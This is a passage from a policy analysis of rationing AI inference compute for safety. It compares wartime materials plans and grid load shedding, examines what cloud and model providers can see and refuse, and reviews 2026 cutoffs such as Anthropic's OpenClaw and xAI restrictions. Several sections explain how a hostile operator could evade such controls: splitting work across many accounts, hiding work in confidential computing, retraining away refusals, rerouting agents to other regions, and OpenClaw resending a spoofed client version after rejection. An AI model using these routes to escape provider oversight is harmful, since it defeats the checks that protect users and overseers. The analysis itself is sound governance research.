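The wartime chain worked because the government was the customer. Military spending was about 42 per cent of the American economy in 1943. When the Navy ordered a ship, it could work out how much steel the ship needed, pass the tickets down through existing contracts, and check whether the ship was delivered.

Most inference has no such customer. Companies buy it for themselves, and no department receives the results or knows how much compute they should have taken. Without a natural claimant, most of these users would need the Class B route and would apply directly to the central allocator. The allocator would then have to judge thousands of separate requests, much as under the Production Requirements Plan. Cloud companies would be in a similar position to the component makers, since they rent out chips without knowing what the renter's customers do with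 them.

The allocator could avoid this by making the big AI developers claimants and letting them divide their allotments among their customers. That would save much paperwork, but the developers would still decide who gets served. During the war, the armed services gained similar power over their contractors, and the board, which had many company executives on its staff, struggled to overrule them.

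Estimates of need would also be much rougher. A tank of a given model takes about the same amount of steel every time, but an agent's token use can vary thirtyfold from run to run. A bill of materials for an agent would need so much slack that an operator could hide other work inside it.

### Steel is easier to classify than agents

A laboratory can measure what an alloy contains. Under the board's instructions, a firm needing 100 pounds of nickel silver castings with 22 per cent nickel was to report 22 pounds of nickel. Even with materials this easy to measure, officials ended up with about 50 classes of metal and a separate list of Class B products.

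GPU-hours, like the metals rationed under the Controlled Materials Plan, are easy to measure. The wartime mills only had to check that a ticket was valid, but a safety ration also depends on the compute being used for the programme named on the ticket, which metering cannot verify.

Classifying by use also draws the allocator into judging what people do with their share. Gropman describes a wartime dispute over newsprint. The board limited how much each publisher could have, and the Army also wanted it to stop publishers from using their newsprint for comic strips. Nelson refused because he thought a government that could ban comic strips would move on to cartoons and eventually to editorials. An allocator that gave tokens to some uses and refused others would often face this pressure, and AI is involved in far more kinds of speech and work than newsprint was.

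### A plan for more output, used to get less

Eberstadt's plan was meant to get as many weapons built as possible, and a ton of steel sent to the wrong factory set production back by roughly a ton's worth. A safety ration, by contrast, may achieve nothing even if it works for 99 per cent of GPU-hours, if the remaining 1 per cent goes to the most dangerous operator.

The evidence about munitions therefore doesn't show whether a ration could restrain an activity. The closest wartime parallel to such restraint is the limitation order, a blunter tool that capped or banned particular goods. The board issued about 350 of them. The Office of Production Management had already used one on refrigerators in 1941. For the last five months of that year, it limited large manufacturers to 55 per cent of their earlier average sales, medium-sized ones to 63 per cent and small ones to 71 per cent. Two of Nelson's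 orders in early 1942 ended production of more than 400 civilian goods made with iron or steel.

These orders came before the Controlled Materials Plan and did not depend on it. Officials could enforce them because they could easily tell whether a factory was making refrigerators. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a ban or cap on a type of agent that inspectors can recognise from outside, but a safety regulator would also worry about many types that inspectors could not recognise this way.

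### Time, and what happens to an unused ration

The wartime plan took eight months to set up. A compute ration that took as long would have missed the whole rise in B200 rental prices from early March 2026 to their November peak.

In the third quarter of 1943, agencies passed on only 93.2 per cent of the carbon steel that the board had allotted to them. The rest could be used later, but idle GPU time cannot be recovered. If the same 6.8 per cent of Blackwell time went unclaimed in a month, about 170 million GPU-hours would be lost, worth around $1.7 billion at $10 an hour. The allocator could let other customers use the idle chips, but would have to remove them when the ticket holder needed the capacity.

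An allocator of inference compute could issue more tickets than there are chips, as the War Production Board did with carbon steel. When the mills fell behind, contractors received their steel late. If operators with tickets for 110 per cent of the chips all tried to run their agents at once, about one in eleven agents could not start. Monthly tickets would not prevent this, because holders could all use them on the same afternoon. The allocator would also need a rule for deciding within minutes whom to cut off, which the board never needed for steel.

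## Cutting off electricity users in a shortage

Electricity, like chip time, is hard to store, so grid operators, the organisations that run regional power networks, already have rules for cutting off customers within minutes. They have also begun to write rules for cutting off data centres. These rules could serve as a model for rationing compute or as a way of doing it.

### How a grid stays in balance

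Generators on a North American grid turn in step and produce alternating current at 60 cycles a second. When customers draw more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Controls at some power plants raise output within seconds. The operator's computers then adjust selected plants every few seconds, and a market picks the cheapest offers of power about every five minutes.

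If the frequency falls too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which slows the remaining ones further and can black out the whole grid. To prevent this, the operator cuts off some customers when supply falls short of demand. This is called load shedding ("load" in the industry means demand, or a customer who creates it).

Customers lose power only after other measures have failed. PJM, the grid operator for parts of the East Coast and Midwest, has three emergency alert levels, and its *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) lists the actions for each.

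| Alert level | Main actions |
|---|---|
| 1 | Call on customers who have agreed to use less in return for payment |
| 2 | Call on more paid and voluntary reductions, and run power plants at their emergency maximum |
| 3 | Use backup generators, lower the voltage so that many devices draw less power, and finally disconnect customers |

In the last step, the grid operator tells local utilities how many megawatts to cut, and the utilities choose the circuits. A utility normally switches off one group of circuits for a while, then restores it and switches off the next. It leaves out circuits that serve listed critical users, such as hospitals.

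### Texas in February 2021

In February 2021, a winter storm froze power plants and gas equipment across Texas. An average of 34,000 megawatts of generating capacity was out of service for over two days, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a report by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and NERC, the nonprofit that sets reliability standards for the grid. This was nearly half the highest winter demand that ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, recorded that year.

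During the cold weather of February 2021, utilities cut off 23,418 megawatts of demand from customers who had paid for uninterrupted service, the largest such cut in American history. That total combines cuts that several grid operators made at different times, according to FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021). ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, accounted for 20,000 megawatts, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*, and more than 4.5 million Texans lost power, some for as long as four days.

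The cuts prevented a total blackout, but outages lasted four days and barely rotated. When an operator sheds this much power and utilities can't cut critical circuits, they have few other circuits to rotate through.

The lists of critical users also left out many of the wells and plants that supply gas to power stations, so utilities cut off their electricity. NBC DFW reported that these power cuts helped shut down some gas wells, and that a shortage of gas at power plants was the second leading cause of the outages.

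This creates a loop, because each cut reduces the gas supply, which reduces generation and forces another cut. If every megawatt of cuts removes a fraction f of a megawatt of generation, the total cut is:

total cut = original shortage ÷ (1 − f)

With a shortage of 10,000 megawatts, the utilities would have to cut about 11,100 megawatts if f were 0.1, and 20,000 if f were 0.5. These values are invented, but they show how a few omissions from a list can make a shortage much worse. Compute has similar dependencies, so an allocator that cut every low-priority agent might stop the ones that monitor other agents for misbehaviour.

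American gas pipelines used a longer list in the 1970s, when federal price controls left them short of gas. The Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, ranked customers by what they used gas for. Homes and small businesses came first, and large industrial boilers came near the bottom, partly because many could burn oil or coal instead. That ranking made sense for limiting economic harm, but a safety ration would need nearly the opposite one, because cutting off an operator who can easily switch to another supplier achieves almost nothing.

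### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas Senate Bill 6, a law about which large customers must give up power, took effect on 20 June 2025 (COMPASS, 2025). It requires the state's utility commission to set standards for new or expanded sites that use more than 75 megawatts, or more than a lower threshold if the commission finds one necessary (Texas Legislature, *S.B. No. 6*). The law provides for three kinds of cut.

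- **Paid cuts.** ERCOT must run a competitive scheme that pays customers of at least 75 megawatts to reduce demand when it expects an emergency. They get at least 24 hours' notice and stay off until the emergency ends or they can safely return. Customers who already cut back when prices rise can't join, which stops ERCOT from paying for reductions that would have happened anyway.
- **Backup power.** Some large sites have generators that can supply at least half their own demand. Once ERCOT has used nearly all its market services, it can have utilities order these sites to run the generators or use less power.
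- **Load shedding.** Utilities must have a procedure for cutting off customers that connect directly to the high-voltage grid after 2025, and must install any necessary equipment before connecting them. Critical industrial customers and critical gas facilities are exempt.

ERCOT must also count the first two kinds of cut when it adjusts electricity prices, so that prices still reflect the shortage.

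The law makes it harder to inflate requests. A company must disclose any similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to drop this one, pay at least $100,000 for a first study, and show that it controls the site. A compute allocator could ask chip buyers for similar evidence, since renters who fear a shortage also reserve more compute than they need.

Data centres sometimes cut their electricity use before anyone forces them to. Energy Connects' *Texas Data Centers, Crypto Miners Reduced Power During Storm* reports that they did this during the January 2026 storm, and quotes an interviewee who thought no operator wanted to be seen running at full power while a school lost electricity.

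### PJM and the limits of federal power

PJM filed a tougher rule with FERC on 13 August 2026, but FERC rejected it. The rule covered new customers that had a peak demand of 50 megawatts or more and did not bring enough generation of their own. They could connect quickly, but PJM would tell utilities to reduce these customers' supply before other customers lost power. An outline that PJM (2026) published in July put these cuts ahead of even the first paid reductions. States and utilities would decide what credit the customers received for being cut.

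PJM also wanted a registry of all large customers, existing and new, with their locations, sizes and backup generators. A government interested in AI could use such a registry to locate some of the biggest data centres.

FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October because it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). The Federal Power Act leaves retail electricity sales to the states, as the commissioners noted in a passage quoted in SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). A rule that treats new customers differently from old ones naturally raises concerns about discrimination, since two identical data centres could have different places in the order of cuts only because one connected a year earlier.

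The federal government has other ways to make data centres give up power. In May 2026, the Department of Energy let PJM, a grid operator serving about 67 million people, curtail data centres and other large users during a heat wave (Zhang 2026, *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts*). Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act gives the department emergency powers that let it act quickly, but they don't set a permanent order in which users are cut off.

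FERC can also require customers to accept early power cuts as a condition of service. In December 2025 it told PJM to create new services for data centres and factories physically connected to a power plant. One is an interim service for customers waiting for grid upgrades, who pay no capacity charge but agree to accept cuts before an emergency begins, according to JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*. FERC largely upheld the order in June 2026, the National Law Review reports.

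Broader rules are still undecided. In June 2026 FERC ordered grid operators to justify or change their treatment of large customers, and they filed proposals on 16 November. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM's proposal would study new power plants and new large customers together in a one-year review, while other operators' proposals covered flexible demand and customers that supply their own capacity. The law firm White & Case explains that FERC bases its authority on the cost of grid upgrades, which feeds into the rates it regulates. That authority is narrower than the power to decide which customers lose electricity in a shortage.

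### How much demand brief cuts could make room for

Grid operators build enough capacity for the few hours of highest demand, and much of it is idle the rest of the time. Argus reports the Electric Power Research Institute's estimate that the grid is under severe strain for less than 1 per cent of the year. It also cites a Duke University study which found that PJM could take on 18 gigawatts of new demand without new infrastructure if customers cut their load by half a per cent, or roughly two days. Half a per cent matches two days if it refers to the year's total, since 0.5 per cent of 8,760 hours is about 44 hours.

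If a rack of 72 Blackwell chips needs about 150 kilowatts, including cooling, 18 gigawatts would power 120,000 racks, two and a half times Epoch AI's estimate for the whole world at the end of 2025. If a lack of electricity is holding back new data centres, agreeing to brief cuts would make inference compute less scarce. That would help AI companies and their customers but weaken any control that depends on a shortage.

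Owners who agreed to the cuts would lose little of their annual income. A rack that earns $720 an hour loses about $32,000 in 44 idle hours, or half a per cent of what it earns in a year. But each idle hour saves only 0.15 megawatt-hours of electricity, so the loss is $4,800 per megawatt-hour saved, against a normal wholesale price of well under $100. Officials and companies at the conference Argus covered said the cuts would not happen without clear financial incentives. Diesel generators cost far less than $4,800 per megawatt-hour to run, so an owner who has them will usually switch to them instead of stopping work.

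### What a compute ration could borrow

The most useful lesson from electricity is to settle the order of cuts before the shortage. Texas requires the switching equipment before a large site connects, while the customer still needs something from the utility. When customers sign a contract, a cloud company could similarly ask them to accept a place in the order of cuts and to name the agents that must keep running, so that nobody has to negotiate during the emergency.

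Offering users a discount to be cut off first can also be applied to inference compute, as the theory of priority service suggests. But the discount would mostly attract honest customers whose work can wait, such as companies summarising old documents, and a fraudster could decline it.

Texas also shows that planners need to test an order of cuts against the whole system, not just customer by customer. Each gas well looked like an ordinary customer to its utility. An allocator that planned to cut 30 per cent of agents could first run an exercise to find out which services fail when those agents stop.

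### Why cutting the power rarely stops an agent

Backup power is the main obstacle. On 22 July 2026, a routine disturbance on PJM's network led data centres drawing about 3,900 megawatts to switch unexpectedly to their own generators, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026). That would be enough to power 26,000 of the racks described above. The event shows that a huge amount of demand can leave the grid very fast without the computers being turned off.

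Texas's Senate Bill 6 lets a site run its generators instead of using less power, and PJM's plan would have done the same. Texas and PJM both treat this as a good result, because their aim is to free grid electricity for other people. It wouldn't help a safety regulator who wanted to stop AI agents, because the agents would still be running. Long cuts would have more effect, since generators need fuel deliveries and Senate Bill 6 doesn't excuse sites from emissions limits.

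A sudden cut to many sites could also harm the grid. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026) reports that the July transfer was the largest in PJM's history and affected voltage and frequency across the eastern grid. In November, PJM proposed rules to keep data centres connected during such disturbances. An authority that wanted to turn off every large AI site would therefore have to work with grid operators to do it in stages, or risk blacking out homes and hospitals.

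Even a cut that worked would be very imprecise. At 150 kilowatts per rack, a 75-megawatt site holds about 500 racks. At the earlier estimate of 300 long-context agents per rack, the site would run about 150,000 agents. If 3,000 of them belonged to a dangerous operator, the cut would stop 49 harmless agents for every dangerous one.

The operator might not need a large site. Ten racks could run the 3,000 agents on 1.5 megawatts, far below the thresholds of 50 megawatts in PJM's plan and 75 megawatts in Texas, so the utility would treat the data centre like any other customer.

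A provider can also move an agent to another region with spare chips by sending the agent's next request there, because its progress consists mostly of text and files. ERCOT's and PJM's rules, by contrast, apply only within their own grids. If chips are scarce everywhere, the provider chooses whose work the moved agents displace.

A power cut still has the advantage of not depending on the AI company's software. If someone had taken over a known data centre's systems, or the company refused to act, disconnecting the site might be the only reliable emergency stop. But a utility controls only the outside supply, so someone would also have to shut down the site's generators, which would probably mean sending people there.

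### Finer control inside the data centre

Data-centre operators can be much more selective than utilities about what they cut. PJM is working with Emerald AI and several data centres, including an Nvidia site in Manassas, Virginia, to study how data centres can use less power by reducing some computing jobs while others continue. PJM calls this compute flexibility.

If a grid operator asked the 500-rack site to cut its demand by a quarter, the site would have to cut about 19 megawatts, which is what 125 racks use. The site's software could first pause training runs and overnight document work, and slow down jobs with no urgent deadline, while hospital agents kept running. Each job would need a label giving its urgency and how long it can pause.

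The grid operator would still specify only how many megawatts to cut, and the data-centre operator would choose which jobs to stop. The data-centre operator would probably protect its best-paying customers and its own projects. It would have little reason to single out the dangerous operator's 3,000 agents, because stopping them would save only 1.5 of the 19 megawatts.

Turning off particular racks wouldn't stop those agents either, because an agent's next request can go to another rack. It would also interrupt every customer whose requests were running on the racks that were turned off. To stop an agent, the provider has to identify the account behind it and refuse its requests, which it can do without cutting power.

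## What AI and cloud companies can see and refuse

To stop an operator's agents, a company must be able to identify that operator among its customers and refuse its requests. The third premise is that some company in the supply chain can do both. The candidates are the cloud company that rents out chips, the company that runs the model, and the maker of the agent's software. Companies that can see more of what an agent does generally control fewer chips.

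### The company that rents out the chips

A cloud company that rents out servers knows who pays for them, how many chips each customer has and for how long, and it can measure how much electricity they use. It doesn't normally look at what the customer's software is doing.

Suppose a fraud ring wants to run 3,000 agents with long contexts on an open model. At the earlier estimate of 300 agents per rack, the ring would need ten racks, or 720 chips, which cost about $5.2 million a month at $10 per chip-hour. The cloud company would see a tenant that pays well and keeps 720 chips busy, just as it would with a business running 3,000 coding agents.

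Companies probably couldn't tell the two apart from electricity readings. In a review of twenty ways to govern inference, Ansari rates monitoring each request's energy use as speculative because no provider offers it and little research supports it.

Confidential computing hides even more from the cloud provider. The chip keeps a customer's data and software in a sealed area that the machine's owner can't read. Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips support it, and Google rents out servers that use it. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want this protection, but a fraud ring could also use it to hide its activity.

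The same technology could also help a regulator confirm which model a company runs without reading anyone's data, because a sealed area can produce a signed statement of which software it is running. Ansari thinks providers could offer this for ordinary model requests within two or three years. The statement would help catch a company that had swapped in a banned model, but not one that used a permitted model for fraud, because it would not show what the model was used for.

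### The companies that run the model

Some customers use AI models without renting chips. They send requests to a managed service that hosts models from several developers, such as Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, or they buy access directly from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Both kinds of company have to process the text of every request, so they can in principle read everything the agent reads and writes.

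These companies also keep detailed usage records. In October 2026, Anthropic began offering customers reports that break down tokens and cost by model, access key, and the user or automated account behind each request, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*.

They can also see most of an agent's tool use. To run a command or send an email, the model writes an instruction. The agent's software carries it out and includes the result in the next request. The company running the model therefore sees the instruction and the reported result, but the action usually happens on the customer's machine.

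A company can look back only as far as its records go. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, but approved customers can have their content left out of the logs or arrange for OpenAI to keep nothing. Google keeps its logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain powerful models. A company that keeps nothing can still block a request as it arrives, but nobody can search past requests for a pattern. Such patterns matter for detecting fraud, where each message may look harmless by itself.

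Privacy law may also limit how closely companies can monitor individual requests. Ansari compares this monitoring to communications surveillance and says it remains unclear whether European and American law allows as much of it as effective enforcement would need.

One proposed way to sort requests without reading them uses the fact that many large models contain separate parts called experts, only some of which process any given token. A log of which experts were active could show whether a customer was writing code or looking up facts. No provider in Ansari's review offers this to customers. The method would separate coding from other work, but a safety ration needs to separate honest coding from dishonest coding.

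### The agent's own software

The program that runs the agent has the most information about what the agent does. OpenClaw, for example, is a free, open-source tool that connects a model to a person's files, messages and other programs, and can run all day without supervision. OpenClaw's guide to using Claude models, *Anthropic*, describes a policy check that tool calls go through before approval. A check like this can stop a single harmful action without cutting off the agent's compute.

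But the operator runs this software and can change it. Anyone who dislikes one of OpenClaw's restrictions can delete it from the code.

The software also supplies the label that identifies it to the provider, so the label is unreliable. Under one login method, OpenClaw sends Anthropic a version number for Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, and Anthropic uses that number to decide which models to allow. If Anthropic rejects the number as too old, OpenClaw takes the newer number from the rejection message and sends the request again. The project documents this openly as a convenience for its users, but a hostile program could do the same in secret.

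### Checking who the customer is

A company that can't judge what a customer is doing can still find out who the customer is. Banks must check their customers' identities, a practice known as "know your customer". Ansari discusses a proposal by the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim to require the same of companies that supply compute for advanced AI.

All four providers in Ansari's review (Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) can trace a request to an account, but not necessarily to a verified person. Anthropic collects identity documents and biometric data only in certain circumstances. OpenAI raises a customer's limits according to how much they have paid, starting at $5 and reaching the top tier at $1,000, so a fraudster can buy higher limits cheaply.

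EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic removed the five-hour usage limit for verified accounts on its $200 plan, while newer accounts could remain under it. A provider could similarly offer higher limits to operators who identify themselves, and this would work better in a shortage, when people want higher limits more.

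Checking customers' identities helps mainly after misuse has occurred, because the provider knows whom to report and can stop the same person from coming back. It is less useful for spotting a first offence, and criminals can evade the check by using stolen documents or hiring someone with a clean record.

### How refusal works

Providers can refuse compute in several ways, and most of them only slow an agent down.

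| Method | What the company does | What happens to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Rejects requests above a set number per minute | Runs more slowly |
| Priority tier | Serves customers who pay more first | Waits, perhaps until night |
| Admission control | Turns new requests away while the chips are full | Tries again later |
| Routing | Sends the request to a smaller model | Carries on with less ability |
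| Content filter | Blocks a request or answer on a forbidden subject | Loses that step, or rephrases it |
| Suspension | Rejects everything from the account | Stops until the operator finds another account or supplier |

Companies sometimes combine these methods. According to OpenClaw's guide, when Claude Sonnet 5.5 declines certain requests about cybersecurity or advanced language models, Anthropic can pass them to the older, weaker Sonnet 5 at the same price, so the customer still gets an answer.

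Heim, who studies the chip supply behind AI, says in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that companies in a shortage prefer rate limits to higher prices because rate limits give everyone some service. This commercial reasoning leads to the same limits for every customer on a plan.

Rate limits restrict how many agents one account can run. An agent that writes 35 tokens a second, at 1,000 tokens per request, sends about two requests a minute. Suppose that each request adds 2,000 new input tokens, as in the earlier example, and that re-read text doesn't count towards the limit. Anthropic's lowest tier allows 30,000 input tokens a minute, enough for about seven such agents. The fraud ring would need about 420 of these accounts to run its 3,000 agents. At the highest tier, which allows 4,000 requests a minute, it would need two.

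A rate limit works against a determined operator only if the company can tell which accounts belong to that operator. Linking two large accounts is easier than linking 420 small ones, but the large ones look like ordinary business customers.

### Which controls are ready

The fifteen mechanisms Ansari rated as ready include nearly everything a company needs to refuse a customer: token counts, account logins, rate limits, filters and suspension. The five that aren't ready would mostly help outsiders check what a company or customer is running. Two of them, mathematical proofs that a particular model produced an answer and signed certificates for each answer, need perhaps five to ten more years of research.

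A rating of "ready" means only that a product exists. Ansari also rated how well each of the 20 mechanisms would withstand attempts to get around it. Thirteen were adequate against a user with few resources, 6 against a user with moderate resources, and 3 against an intelligence service or a sophisticated criminal network. The ratings are one person's judgement, although a second reviewer scored seven of the mechanisms for readiness, agreeing on five and differing by one step on the other two.

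A customer who can retrain a model can remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Retraining doesn't remove rate limits or account suspensions, because the company running the model applies them from outside the model. But these controls apply only if the customer runs the retrained model on that company's service.

### How much compute the leading developers can watch

A developer sees only the requests that run on chips it uses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much compute each of the five best-supplied developers had at the end of 2025, in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

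| Developer | H100 equivalents | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | The electrical capacity it disclosed, 1.9 gigawatts |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | One large Amazon site, plus an OpenAI memo putting it at 1.4 gigawatts |
| xAI | 600,000–700,000 | Its data centres in Memphis, plus smaller sites |
| Google DeepMind | Under 2 million | Slightly less than half of Google's working chips |
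| Meta's AI lab | About 1 million | A first guess of half of what Meta owned |

The world had about 16 million H100 equivalents in operation if new chips take three months to install, and about 12 million if they take six. Epoch AI concludes that the five developers together probably used less than half of that total. OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 per cent between them. The figures for Google and Meta are the least certain, because outsiders can't see how the two companies divide their chips between AI labs and other uses.

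The developers' share has probably grown since. OpenAI was quadrupling its compute each year while the world's total tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic both kept that pace through 2026, their joint share would be 20 to 27 per cent by the end of the year. If the other three developers' compute grew only as fast as the world's total, the five's joint share would rise from roughly 35–45 per cent to 40–52 per cent. Anthropic's rental of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre doesn't change this total, because both companies are among the five. Epoch AI calculates that at these growth rates, two developers starting with a joint 20 per cent would hold about 80 per cent within five years, though it doubts such growth can continue for that long.

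Nobody has a full account of how the rest of the world's AI compute is used. According to Epoch AI, likely candidates include smaller language-model companies, open models, image and video generation, biology, robotics, and the systems that choose posts and ads on social networks. Google and Meta alone owned about a third of the world's AI compute, and about half of that went to uses like these or to Google's cloud customers.

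Much of this compute isn't a safety concern, because chips like those that rank Instagram posts for Meta aren't available to a rogue agent. The third premise concerns the chips that customers rent to run open models, where the cloud company sees only the chips and no developer sees the requests. Epoch AI doesn't estimate how many of these there are, but even if they provide only a few per cent of the world's compute, they would far outnumber the fraud ring's 720 chips.

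### What Sora's closure and Google's cap on Meta stopped

Companies refused compute to customers many times in 2026, and those cases are a better guide to how they use these powers than a list of mechanisms.

The simplest refusal is to close a whole product, which requires no knowledge of any customer. OpenAI began to shut down its video-generation service, Sora, in the spring, when four million developers a week were using its coding agent, Codex. Scientific American presents the closure as a sign of pressure on compute but gives no explanation from OpenAI. Generating video takes a lot of chip time, so a shortage is plausible, but Sora may also have earned too little. There is no sign that safety was the reason. The closure stopped no agents, and if the chips went to Codex, it allowed more of them to run.

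Constantin (2026), in *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta*, relays a *Financial Times* report that Google capped Meta's use of Gemini because it couldn't supply as much capacity as Meta wanted. The limits affected several clients but hit Meta especially hard.

A lack of capacity is the most likely reason, since other clients also faced limits and Google was short enough of chips to rent some from SpaceX. But Google and Meta compete in advertising and AI, and neither would comment, so outsiders can't tell whether Google made its deepest cuts where they hurt a rival or where demand was largest.

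Meta told its staff to use tokens more efficiently and moved more of its work to its own model, Muse Spark. It was already trying to depend less on outside suppliers. No report says any of its agents stopped. Few other customers could have done the same, because Meta owned roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute.

Meta had been using Gemini to remove harmful content and scams, so a cut based on capacity fell partly on work that protects people. Google could see the account and the number of tokens, but it capped only the total, so Meta had to decide which work to prioritize.

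### How Anthropic cut off OpenClaw, then let it back

Anthropic's refusal targeted a type of software, and it came closest to a ration on agents. The company sells Claude subscriptions for a flat monthly fee of $20 to $200, with limits on use. In late March, heavy users complained that they were using up their five-hour allowance in 20 minutes, and Anthropic told subscribers that their allowances would run out faster at peak hours.

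On 4 April, Anthropic went further and stopped letting subscriptions cover outside agent tools, starting with OpenClaw, as The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reported. People could still use OpenClaw with Claude if they paid per token. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) reports that subscribers got a one-off credit worth a month's fee, or a refund if they asked.

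The new rule didn't last long. Later in April, OpenClaw's documentation, quoted by the technology site Kocpc, said Anthropic staff had told the project that one way of using a subscription was allowed again. In May, Anthropic announced that subscriptions would officially cover outside tools from 15 June, but only through a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200, spent at the full price per token (VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026)).

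At the April price for Claude Sonnet 4.6, $3 per million input tokens, a $20 credit would pay for about seven jobs a month like the 30-round one in the earlier example, which processes 930,000 input tokens. This estimate ignores output and any discount for re-read text. OpenAI saw a chance to win customers. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, offered new business customers two months of free Codex.

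The separate credit never took effect, because Anthropic paused it on 15 June, the day it was due to start. Outside tools kept drawing from ordinary subscription limits, according to the company's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026). The same page, updated in October, says this still applies to people who sign in with their subscription. After six months and several reversals, subscribers could again run OpenClaw on a flat-rate plan.

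### Whether Anthropic's motive was capacity, commerce or safety

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, gave capacity as the reason. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* quotes his statement that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools".

The technical explanation is plausible. Anthropic designs its own tools to reuse saved results, and VentureBeat reports that OpenClaw and similar tools often did this badly. In the 30-round job, the chips process 60,000 new tokens if the tool saves everything, but all 930,000, about 15 times as many, if it saves nothing.

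Anthropic's response to getting more chips also supports him. On 6 May it announced a deal for all the capacity at SpaceX's Colossus 1, which has over 220,000 Nvidia chips. The same day, it doubled the five-hour limits for Claude Code and ended the peak-hour reduction. A week later it raised weekly limits by half until August (Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026)). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold growth and seen something like eightyfold (quoted by Gergely in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers).

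Commercial motives clearly played a part too. Cherny said Anthropic was "prioritizing our customers using our products and API", and Claude Code, which competes with OpenClaw, stayed within the subscription. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI in February, accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's popular features and then locking out open-source tools. But Cherny himself contributed changes that made OpenClaw better at reusing saved results, which lowered costs for its users and suggests he was not trying to destroy it.

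The two motives are hard to separate because a flat-rate customer who uses a lot of chip time both strains capacity and loses the company money. *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (Mehta, 2026) reports that in July Anthropic also moved its strongest public model, Fable 5, from subscriptions to payment by use. Anthropic chose to make this change, whereas an earlier restriction on the same model came from a US government order.

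Cherny didn't give safety as a reason in April. An agent that runs unsupervised with access to someone's email and files poses risks, but Anthropic let anyone who paid by the token keep using the same agent.

### Which OpenClaw agents stopped

Nobody has published a count of how many agents stopped. The Next Web reports, without naming a source, that more than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw were running at the time, and says some users faced costs 10 to 50 times higher than before. Hobbyists and people working alone were the most likely to stop their agents, because they couldn't justify the higher costs.

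Others could pay Anthropic by the token or connect OpenClaw to a model from OpenAI or a Chinese company, and some looked into running a model on their own computers. The hypothetical fraud scheme described earlier, which makes $40 for every dollar spent on tokens, could easily have covered the full price. So the change probably stopped many harmless agents and very few harmful ones, as price theory predicts when an allocator sorts users by how much they will pay.

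The case shows that a developer can single out a category of agent software and change the terms for it within days. It is weaker evidence that a developer could keep out software whose makers tried to hide it. Anthropic's terms forbid outside developers from routing requests through their users' subscriptions. OpenClaw can now start Anthropic's own program on the user's computer and pass the work through that, which Anthropic has so far accepted.

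### The ban on xAI's developers

In January 2026 Anthropic cut off developers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, who had been using Claude through the coding program Cursor. Anthropic could therefore refuse one organisation's staff even though they used Claude through another company's product. This is the refusal that most resembles what a safety allocator would need, although it had nothing to do with a shortage.

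Gergely thinks Anthropic probably wanted to stop xAI from using Claude's answers to improve its own model, Grok. That is a commercial motive, though developers also have a safety interest in keeping others from copying their models' abilities. Four months after the ban, Anthropic rented xAI's data centre.

Banning xAI was easier than finding the fraud ring because Anthropic already knew which company it wanted to refuse, and xAI's developers were real employees of a well-known firm using an ordinary commercial product. A safety allocator would often start without knowing the company or the product, and would have only a suspicion about what some of its customers' agents were doing.

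## What governments can order companies to do with compute

Companies turned customers away in 2026 for their own reasons, mostly capacity and money. To stop an agent for safety reasons, a government would have to make a company refuse a customer it was willing to serve. The Defense Production Act, the best-known American law for directing industry in a shortage, mostly does the reverse by making companies supply the government first.

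### What is left of the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began, and modelled it on the statutes that gave Roosevelt control of wartime industry. The original version let the president requisition property, ration consumer goods, and fix wages and prices (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*). Congress let four of the Act's seven parts, or titles, lapse in 1953, including those on requisition and prices, so the president can no longer use it to seize chips or cap their rental prices.

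Title I of the Defense Production Act is still in force and gives the president three powers. The president can require a company to accept defence contracts, require it to fill them before any others, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defence. Presidents have delegated these powers to federal departments by sector. The Commerce Department handles whatever falls outside areas such as energy, food and health, so it would probably handle compute.

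The first two powers work through rated orders, marked DO or DX. *Priorities and Materials Allocations under Defense Production Act* (Fasick, 1978), a letter from Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), encloses the Commerce Department's rules. Under these rules, a supplier fills DX orders before DO orders, and DO orders before unrated ones. It fills orders with the same rating in the order they arrive. The supplier must put the same rating on its own purchases for the job, and may buy only as much as the job needs.

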